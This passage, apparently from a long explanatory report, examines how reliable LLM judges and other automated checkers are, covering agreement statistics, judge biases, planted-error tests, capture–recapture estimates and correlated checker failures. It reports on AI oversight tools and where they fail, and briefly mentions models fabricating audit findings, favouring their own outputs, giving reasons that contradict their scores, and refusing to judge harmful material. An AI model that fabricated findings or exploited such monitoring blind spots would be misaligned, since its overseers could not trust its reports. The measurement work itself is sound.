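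The invented calculation probably makes retrying look more reliable than it is in one respect. It gives every bad attempt the same independent 10% chance of passing, but a real checker tends to miss particular kinds of error. If the AI system's attempts at a request keep containing an error that the checker can't detect, the first such attempt will pass, even though the checker catches 90% of bad attempts overall. A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses.

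## How often LLM judges agree with human labels

The calculations above treat a checker's error rates as known. For an LLM judge, researchers usually report how often its verdicts agree with human labels, and they count every disagreement as the judge's error.

Much of the popularity of LLM judges comes from one early result. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had experts compare pairs of chatbot answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, picked the same winner as the experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. GPT-4 is now outdated as a judge, but most validation still relies on raw agreement percentages like this one, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes observe in *Reliability without Validity* (2026).

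### Allowing for luck

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two raters will agree some of the time by chance. Suppose a person and a judge each approve 90% of outputs, and they agree on 90%. If both had approved outputs at random, they would both have approved 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both rejected 1%, so they would have agreed on 82% anyway. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that:

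κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By a common convention, values between 0.4 and 0.6 count as moderate.

In this example, the judge and the person each reject 100 of 1,000 outputs, but only 50 of those rejections overlap. They agree on 90% of outputs, yet the judge misses half of the ones the person rejects. A checker that approved everything would also agree with the person on 90% of outputs, but its kappa would be 0 because that is the agreement expected by chance.

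Kappa's weakness is that it changes with the base rate. The invented company's checker, with its 90% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate, has a kappa of 0.89 when 20% of outputs are bad but only 0.30 when 0.5% are. A vendor could therefore raise a checker's kappa by testing it on a set with a higher share of bad outputs. Kappa gives some protection against a misleadingly high agreement percentage, but a buyer still needs the detection and false-alarm rates.

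### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The models ranged from small, cheap models such as Qwen 3 8B to some of the strongest available that spring, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge chose between pairs of answers from three public benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with expert votes. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs in mathematics, coding and other subjects, labelled by which answer is correct rather than which one people like. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer.

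Raw agreement on MT-Bench was 79% to 85%, similar to the 2023 result, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Depending on the judge, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below raw agreement, a gap that Norman and colleagues call kappa deflation. The gap averaged 38.6 points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues associate an 85% agreement score on MT-Bench with a kappa of about 0.48, but chance agreement explains only part of that gap. They put chance agreement at about one third, since a rater can prefer either answer or call a tie. Correcting 85% for that gives a kappa of 0.78. The two numbers probably cover different comparisons, because raw agreement leaves out those that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. A kappa of 0.48 would mean that the judges matched people on only about two thirds of all comparisons. Much of the gap therefore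 seems to come from cases where people saw no clear winner and the judge named one.

The RewardBench figures fit this explanation. RewardBench's labels contain no ties, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6% of them. Correcting for a 50% chance of guessing right gives 0.91, close to the reported kappa of 0.90. Failing to recognise a tie is still a fault in a judge, especially for a company that wants to know whether a new version of its system is better than the old one.

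The judges' kappas varied much more between benchmarks than the MT-Bench results alone would suggest:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |
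| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. That is a fall of 15 places in the paper's full table, though the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Some of this movement is noise. The kappas of the judges ranked fifth to 15th on MT-Bench are all within 0.03 of one another, and the margin of error on each is about that size, so Llama's fifth place is weak evidence that it was better than the judges ranked just below it. Its low score on JudgeBench is harder to attribute to noise, since it picked the correct answer only 66% of the time, when random guessing would get 50%.

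MT-Bench also shows hardly any of the progress between generations of models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench scores may well understate the newest models' ability, because the researchers switched off or restricted their step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison even.

### Order, length and a model's own work

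A judge that compares two answers may have position bias, which means it favours the first or the second answer regardless of what they contain. Researchers test for this by swapping the answers and running the judge again. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparison, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of JudgeBench ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem to a lesser degree. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox, but high repeatability is compatible with position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

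Stronger models did better. Swapping the order of the answers changed about 2% of JudgeBench verdicts for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with an average of 17% across the 17 judges that took this test. An average bias close to zero can be misleading. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no overall preference for either position, but swapping still changed 14% of its MT-Bench verdicts, presumably because the changes went in both directions and cancelled out. Running every comparison in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie removes most of the problem, but doubles the number of comparisons. This form of bias does not affect a judge that passes or fails a single refund reply, because there is no second answer to compare it with.

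Verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, was a prominent complaint about earlier judges. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is encouraging, but they used one set of instructions and caution against assuming that the problem has gone away. The correlation is also a crude measure of bias, since a judge may rightly choose a longer answer because it is more complete.

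Self-preference bias occurs when a model rates its own outputs more highly than they deserve. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported it in 2024, and it matters to any company that uses the same model to write and check replies. There is little evidence on recent models. Verma, Saha and colleagues' *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges on the plans that AI agents make for using software tools, and GPT-5.4 was both a judge and one of the systems whose plans were judged. It did not favour its own plans overall, but on one of the four criteria, whether the steps were in the right order, it overrated them by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with no more than 0.008 for other systems' plans. The researchers noticed this after the fact and did not run a controlled test, so they could not rule out another cause.

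Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, alongside raw agreement.
2. Run every comparison in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times, with the model's randomness setting at zero and stored answers switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
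5. If the judge's repeatability exceeds 0.95, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

A company could complete all five steps and still not know how the judge handles the company's refund replies. Since rankings changed so much between public benchmarks, the company should also label a few hundred of its own outputs, including as many bad ones as it can find.

### How much the task matters

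LLM judges do best when the question is narrow and the criteria are clear. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) started with 37 models and five styles of instruction, then dropped the weaker ones in stages. The test had 534 items in eight groups, with questions such as whether an answer contains personal information, encourages harm, or is correct according to a reference. GPT-4o with instructions to reason step by step did best, with an F1 of 0.96. The 12 models left in the last stages also gave stable verdicts, with at least 95.5% agreement across five runs.

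GPT-4o is an old model, so current ones can probably do at least as well on questions like these. But the labels came from one person, and about half the items were bad. An F1 of 0.96 on such a set could mean that the judge catches 96% of bad items and wrongly flags 4% of good ones. At the invented company, where 0.5% of outputs are bad, about 11% of the outputs that such a judge flagged would be bad.

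Content filters blocked so much of the harmful material that Biskupski and Kleber had to exclude OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to give a verdict. A company that wants a judge to screen for harmful content should first check for both problems.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six models to rate the same 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, with 25 from each. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls when one rater scores consistently higher than another, even if both put the items in the same order.

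Agreement between the average person and the average model was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The paper recommends 0–5, but its lead over 0–100 is probably too small to matter, and on the MT-Bench items agreement was highest with 0–10. Agreement varied much more with what was being rated than with the scale. The table below shows agreement with the 12 people on the 0–5 scale. The last column is an estimate of how well a thirteenth person would have agreed with them, calculated from how consistent the 12 were with one another.

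| Items | Average of six models | One more person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| ToxiGen (toxic statements) | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.52 | 0.58 |

On four of the six benchmarks, the models' average rating agreed with the panel at least as well as another person's would have. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because averaging six ratings removes some of the noise in each. But GPT-4o by itself had an agreement of 0.82 over all 150 items, compared with an estimated 0.77 for one more person. Mistral 7B, the weakest model, had an agreement of 0.60. So a good LLM judge can replace a single human rater on a fair range of tasks, though people still agreed better with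 one another on summaries and chatbot answers. With only 25 items per benchmark, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

Long conversations are harder to judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents, 120 in retail and 122 in telecoms. Three trained people scored the conversations, which took them about 24 to 36 minutes each. The people and the models gave similar average scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns and whether it asked for confirmation when needed.

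The people and the LLM judges were furthest apart on safety. For telecoms conversations, the people's average for irreversible action safety was 0.99 out of 1, while both judges averaged about 0.2. On safety recall, the people averaged 0.86 and the judges about 0.2. In retail the gaps were in the same direction but much smaller. Singh and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement came from how the judges scored handovers. When a customer has a locked SIM card, passing the call to a person is the safe choice, but the judges sometimes gave the agent credit for this and sometimes marked it down for not finishing the job.

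The judges also struggled to count how many turns an agent took to recover from a speech-recognition error. In telecoms, human annotators counted an average of 1.7 turns, GPT-4.1 counted 0.4 and GPT-5 counted 0.9. Any recovery takes at least one turn, so averages below one suggest that the judges miscounted. People found the counting hard too. In one set of telecoms conversations, the three annotators' averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns.

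Singh and colleagues compared average scores, not verdicts on single conversations, so their evidence is stronger for disagreement between the judges and humans than for agreement. Averages as far apart as 0.99 and 0.2 are possible only if the raters disagreed on many conversations. Similar averages are much weaker evidence of agreement, since a judge could give high scores to the wrong conversations and still match the human average. The main comparison also relies on one annotator's scores. Another annotator's retail averages were identical on every measure in all three versions of the test, which is hard to explain if that person scored each version separately.

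The results on agents' plans are the most discouraging. Verma and colleagues wrote 3,808 tasks for agents with access to between eight and 19 software tools, and worded each request in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The hard version was vaguer but had the same correct plan. Five models wrote a total of 53,608 usable plans. Six judges scored each plan on the choice of tools, the inputs to each tool, the order of the steps, and whether the plan covered the whole request, once with the correct plan provided and once without it.

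There were too many plans for people to label, so a fixed scoring program supplied the ground truth. For each plan, alignment is 100% if the judge's scores match the program's exactly and falls in proportion to the difference. When the judges did not have the correct plan, their alignment on plans written by Llama 3.3 70B was about 95% for easy requests and about 84% for hard ones.

A judge could get close to those figures without reading anything. Under this scoring, a judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the planning model's own average score. For Llama 3.3 70B on hard requests, that is 84.5%, and the six judges scored between 83.3% and 84.6%. They did somewhat better on GPT-5.4's plans, scoring 78% to 81% where full marks for everything would have scored about 73%. Like raw agreement, a raw alignment score doesn't show whether a judge is any better than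 a checker that approves everything.

Part of the problem was that the instructions told judges to start from full marks. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting point to half marks, alignment on hard requests rose by four to six points for the two weakest planning models but by one point or less for the other three. Letting one of the judges, QwQ-32B, reason before answering made almost no difference.

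Showing judges the correct plan helped some of them and hurt others. QwQ-32B gained about three points on Llama 3.3 70B's hard plans, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment, averaged over the benchmark, fell by 3.9 points. Gemini did about as well with the correct plan for a different task as with the right one, which suggests that it made little use of the plan's contents.

Some of the disagreements arose because the program scored a plan wrongly. In one case, an agent had to assess the timing and amount of a card payment, then combine the two results. It assessed them in the opposite order from the reference plan, which made no difference to the outcome. QwQ-32B gave it full marks for order, but the program gave it 0.33. To test the program, Verma and colleagues had people review its scores on 120 hard plans, and the reviewers agreed with 92.7% of the scores. After the reviewers' corrections,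 the judges' alignment on these plans ranged from 68% to 79%, and GPT-OSS-120B replaced QwQ-32B in first place. Each plan had only one reviewer, who saw the program's scores before deciding whether to agree, which may have made the program look more accurate than it is.

### When the labels are wrong

A judge's agreement with a person is less informative when that person is often wrong. If two reviewers are each right on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other on 82% of outputs. A judge that was never wrong would agree with either of them on only 90%, and a judge that agreed with each of them on 82% would be as accurate as they are, provided its mistakes were also independent. This is the best argument for taking the 2023 MT-Bench result seriously, since GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with one another. But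 an agreement figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how often people agree on the same task.

Averaging several reviewers' labels helps if their mistakes are independent, but it doesn't correct mistakes they share. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and 20 of those contain an error that reviewers cannot see by reading, such as a subtle fault in a long piece of code. The reviewers label only the other 80 as bad. A judge that flags exactly those 80 gets a kappa of 1, although it misses a fifth of the bad outputs. A better judge that flags all 100 bad outputs and nothing else gets a kappa of 0.88, because the 20 that reviewers missed are counted as false alarms.

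This is most likely to happen when the work is too hard for the reviewers to assess, which is also where a company might most want an automated checker. GPT-4o's results suggest how large the difference can be. It agreed with people's preferences on 83% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties, but on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect correctness, it picked the right answer only 67% of the time. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the drop can't be attributed to the labels alone. Still, validating GPT-4o only against human preferences would not have revealed its lower accuracy on JudgeBench.

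For difficult work, the labels have to come from something other than a person's reading of the output. Researchers can run code against tests, use problems with known answers, or insert errors into good outputs, as the Judge Reliability Harness does, so that they know where the errors are.

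## Tests with errors planted on purpose

A researcher plants an error by taking a correct output and making it wrong. If a reply promises a refund "within five working days", as the policy requires, the researcher might change "five" to "fifteen". The researcher then runs the checker on both versions and can count its mistakes without asking people for labels.

Some alterations make a correct answer wrong, and these should change the checker's verdict. Others, such as a new layout, a paraphrase, or extra length that adds no content, should not. Researchers need both kinds because a checker that rejected everything would catch every planted error, and one that gave every output the same score would never change its score when the layout changed.

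### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Software from RAND, an American research institute, generates both sorts of test for any LLM judge. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tried it on four benchmarks in *Judge Reliability Harness*. In FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is dangerous or harmful. PERSUADE consists of school essays, which the judge marks from 1 to 6. AgentHarm contains records of AI agents responding to harmful requests over many steps. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AgentHarm, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 in place of Sonnet, whose written reasoning often contradicted its score.

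For the first three benchmarks, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers and Gemini 3 Pro checked that each rewrite had the intended effect. Human reviewers then found nothing to correct. The agent records were harder to alter convincingly. One model planned the edits and another made them message by message, but people still had to correct 14 of the 16 records meant to contain a violation, mainly because GPT-4o's safety guardrails interfered. They corrected only two of the 16 meant to satisfy the rubric.

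The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one.

| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 74% | 53% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 62% | 48% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% | 53% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 69% | 61% | 37% | 81% |

No judge was consistently reliable, and Llama 4 Maverick did as well as any other, despite being by far the cheapest. When a rewrite should have reversed the verdict, the judges gave the expected answer 63% of the time on HarmBench and 50% on FORTRESS, the latter no better than chance. Some of those failures may be due to the test rather than the judges. If GPT-4o mini was supposed to make a harmless answer harmful but produced something tame, a judge was right to keep its verdict.

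Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than wording changes do, but their PERSUADE results support this only weakly. The judges averaged between 35% and 53% after layout changes, but they averaged only 38% on exact duplicates of the essays, so most of the inconsistency was present without any change in layout.

Opus 4.5 gave the expected verdict on 15 of the 16 agent records that met the rubric (93.75%), but on only 11 of the 16 with a planted violation (68.75%). It may be too lenient a judge, but 16 records of each kind are too few to be sure. The exact 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 16 runs from 41% to 89%, and if Opus were equally good at both tasks, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in six. The other three judges each caught 14 of the 16 violations, and the interval for that result, 62% to 98%, overlaps heavily with Opus's.

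Most of the other tests used ten items, so a single item moves the score by ten percentage points, and a score of 70% is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%. Some of the HarmBench tests must have used more, because a score of 53.33% is impossible with ten items. A company could reasonably use the harness to find where its judge needs a closer look, but it would need hundreds of items per test to choose between two judges.

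### Two tests from 2024

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had already built a much larger set, called FBI. They took GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 500 prompts and had the same model add 22 kinds of error, from spelling mistakes to wrong formulas. Students vetted every altered answer. The final set had 1,884 answers with errors and 516 with harmless changes.

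On average, the five judges in the study missed more than half of the planted errors. GPT-4 Turbo, asked for an explanation and a score, failed to mark down 54% of the answers with factual errors and 25% of those with reasoning errors. Giving it a scoring rubric raised those figures to 73% and 33%. But the rubric also raised the share of scores that stayed the same after harmless changes, from 71% to 96%. The rubric used a three-point scale, and its main effect was probably to make the judge less likely to change its score for any reason.

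Giving the checkers a correct answer to compare against helped a great deal. GPT-4 Turbo then gave full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual errors and 4% of those with reasoning errors. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to only 1% of the answers with factual errors, but it also withheld them from 87% of the answers with harmless changes, so as a filter on live outputs it would have sent nearly everything to a person for review.

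OpenAI used planted errors to train a checker as well as to test it. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), it paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also had to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not enforce this strictly. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that would be rated highly.

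CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But both models also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, because the contractors deleted some of its false claims. The critiques did not help significantly on hard competition problems, where contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs worked. OpenAI had found the faulty programs by sampling many solutions until one looked right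 but was wrong, and the critics could not spot the faults either.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers planted errors in longer and more complicated material, and newer models still missed many of them. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted 472 failures in the work of AI research agents, which search for sources and write reports. The failures were in the agents' reasoning, their use of tools or their finished reports. Two annotators checked every pair of original and damaged versions, and agreed with a kappa of 0.86. Of 14 judges, the best detected 45.7% of the reasoning failures, 54.5% of the tool failures and 47.5% of the report failures.

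In these figures, a judge succeeded only if it scored the original strictly higher than the damaged version, so a tie counted as a miss. Qwen3 32B scored 0% on reasoning failures, almost certainly because it gave both versions the same score, since random preferences would have been right about half the time. Tied scores are no use for finding the failure, but they don't mean that the judge preferred the worse version.

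Judging a record step by step worked much better than judging it whole. GPT-5.4 went from 37% to 56% on failures in the agent's process, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24% to 55%. Wang and colleagues measured only which version scored higher, so their results don't show how many false alarms a step-by-step judge would raise on a long record with nothing wrong in it.

Planted errors were even harder to find in scientific papers. *ProReviewer* (2026) compared several AI reviewing systems, and the best, also called ProReviewer, reported the planted error in only 27% of 115 papers. The software sometimes noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review. Doddapaneni and colleagues saw a similar problem in 2024, when judges mentioned a mistake in their explanations but did not lower the score.

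The amount of material given to a model at once also affects how many errors it finds. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found 21 of 36 planted errors in the runs it completed. It found only four of the other 144, as it began to fabricate findings when given large batches of documents. In an earlier study, *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a model checking data extracted from research papers had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It approved nine of ten wrong publication dates, missed two swapped columns, and cited page numbers to support incorrect entries.

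Short pieces of code with a clear specification are a different matter. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave 12 models 114 pairs of modules, one correct and one buggy, in a language that describes digital circuits. The models saw one module at a time. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but several rejected a great deal of correct code:

| Model | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
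|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

A test with only buggy modules would have ranked GPT-4.1 above Claude Haiku 5.5. GPT-4.1 made some of its errors because it had to state its verdict before its reasons. When Mahmud told it to trace the logic before giving a verdict, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%.

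A checker can be right to reject code but give an invented bug as the reason. Mahmud had two models compare the stated reasons with the real defects, used a third to settle disagreements, and personally checked every reason they marked false. About 94% of correct rejections named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of buggy modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Invented bugs can also survive a lot of review. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 AI agents endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

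### Seeding a live stream

A company can plant errors in its own work, too. Suppose it slips 50 replies with known errors into the day's queue, unmarked, and removes them before anything goes out. The checker catches 40 of them, or 80%. It also flags 120 real replies that people then confirm are bad. If the checker catches real errors at the same rate as planted ones, there were about 150 bad real replies, and it missed about 30.

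In general, if the company plants S errors, the checker catches s of them, and people confirm n real errors among its flags, the estimated number of real errors is

N = n × S/s.

*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) traces the method to Mills, who in 1972 had one member of a software team plant errors in a program for another to find.

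This method estimates how many errors the checker missed without anyone reading the outputs that passed, where errors are rare and hard to find. But with only 50 planted errors, the estimate is rough. If the checker catches 40 of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 66% to 90%, which puts the total number of errors between about 133 and 181 and the number missed between 13 and 61. If it caught 400 of 500 planted errors, the total would be between roughly 144 and 157.

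In replies to customers, each missed error reaches one customer, so the number of misses is also the number of people affected. But in software, a bug may affect every user or none. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) points out that turning a count of remaining defects into a failure rate requires knowing how people use the program.

### Whether planted errors are as easy to find as real ones

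The estimate depends on this assumption, which Mahmud tested directly. For 42 of the circuit designs, he had both a real bug written by a language model and a planted one, made by changing one operator in the correct code. Twelve models checked both versions of each design, giving 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. They missed the real bug in 28 verdicts and the planted one in nine.

The models caught 495 of the 504 planted bugs and 476 of the real ones, so the formula gives an estimate of 476 × 504/495, or about 485, real bugs in total. That is only 4% below the true total, which was also 504. But the company wanted to know how many real bugs the models had missed, and the estimate implies about nine when there were 28.

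If the invented company's checker also missed real errors three times as often as planted ones, it would catch only 40% of the real ones. The 120 it found would then imply 300 bad replies, with 180 missed instead of 30. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for refund replies. The ratio is uncertain even for circuits, because the 504 verdicts came from 12 models reading the same 42 designs, so a few difficult designs could account for much of the gap. Still, ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator is easier to notice than a language model's own bug, which sits in code written to look right.

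In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, McAleese and colleagues found that the inserted bugs were harder for people to catch, and more severe, than bugs contractors had found in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. This is not surprising, since the contractors who inserted bugs were trying to get them past a critic, and somebody had already noticed the comparison bugs. Neither group included bugs that nobody had noticed. Planted errors can therefore be too easy or too hard to catch, depending on who makes them and how.

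The estimate also depends on the mix of errors. According to the 2010 paper on spreadsheets, planting errors has worked for estimating how many easy errors remain but failed for hard ones. A company can reduce the problem by making a separate estimate for each type of error. Suppose the checker caught 24 of 25 planted formatting mistakes and 16 of 25 planted false statements. If the 120 real errors it found were 48 formatting mistakes and 72 false statements, the estimated total is 48/0.96 + 72/0.64, or about 163. That means about 43 missed errors, compared with 30 when the two types are combined.

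Planting errors only tests a checker on the types of error that somebody thought to plant. Errors written by a language model can each look realistic but still cover too few types. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of the model's faulty programs for students' work. But 68% of the model's errors were faulty conditions or boundaries, while 28% of the students' programs had errors that fitted none of the named categories.

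*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an illustrative example of an error that few people would think to plant. An AI system counts the sites in one state that hold a certain chemical and answers 2. The right answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in the location column years ago. The query runs, the column exists and the arithmetic is correct. A checker could do extremely well on tests that change numbers and table names and still miss this error every time.

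CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs and learned not to report many types of error that were rare among them, so it did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones. A company that adjusts its checker until it catches the planted errors should expect the same result, and should keep some planted errors out of that process.

The best errors to plant are probably the company's own confirmed failures, taken from complaints and escalated cases, with the names and numbers changed. Researchers similarly use real defects to test code reviewers. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) has 584 cases with known defects, and the best AI reviewers found about a third of them. Comments from one commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8% of the defects. Such collections include only defects that somebody has already found. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that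 coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, counts 2,445 known bugs and treats that as a minimum because its data put no upper limit on the true number.

A company can also estimate how many errors its checker misses without planting any, by running a second checker and counting the errors that both find. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses this method, called capture–recapture, for pairs of human inspectors. If one checker finds 120 real errors, another finds 100, and 80 are on both lists, then the first caught 80% of what the second found. That suggests its 120 are about 80% of all the errors, which again puts the total at about 150. This method avoids the question of whether planted errors resemble real ones, but it assumes that the two checkers miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the estimated total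 will be too low.

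## Whether several checkers make the same mistakes

The capture–recapture estimate and the usual argument for running a second checker both assume that the two checkers miss errors independently. The company's checker misses 10% of the day's 5,000 bad outputs, so 500 reach customers. If a second checker also misses 10%, and its misses are unrelated to the first one's, only 1% get past both, and the number reaching customers falls to 50.

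Real checkers may share blind spots, and the correlation between their misses measures how far they do. For each bad output, let X be 1 if one checker misses it and 0 if not, and let Y be the same for the other checker. Each has an average of m, the miss rate, and a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). The share that both miss is the average of X × Y, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation r times the two standard deviations, so

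joint miss rate = m² + r × m(1 − m).

With m at 10% and r at 0.5, this gives 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%, so 275 bad outputs get through instead of 50. The second checker still catches 90% of all bad outputs, but only 45% of the ones the company bought it to catch, which are those that the company's checker missed.

| Correlation r | Bad outputs both miss | Bad outputs on which they disagree | Capture–recapture estimate of what both miss |
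|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 900 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 140 | 720 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 275 | 450 | 12 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

As the checkers become more alike, they disagree less, so the company's estimate of missed errors falls even as more bad outputs reach its customers.

Checkers can miss the same errors without influencing each other if some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 bad outputs contain a subtle error that each of two checkers misses 73% of the time, while each misses only 3% of the other 4,500. Each checker then misses 500 in total, and on any given output their misses are independent. But about 270 outputs get past both, almost as many as with a correlation of 0.5.

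A second checker also raises false alarms. If its false-alarm rate is 2% and its false alarms are independent of the first checker's, reviewers who read everything that either checker flags get about 19,500 extra false alarms a day. If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewers also find 225 extra bad outputs a day, or one for every 88 extra flags, compared with one for every five or six flags from the first checker alone.

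### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method is most useful if the versions rarely fail on the same input, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

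Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

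Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. All the shared faults that the researchers had found by then appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

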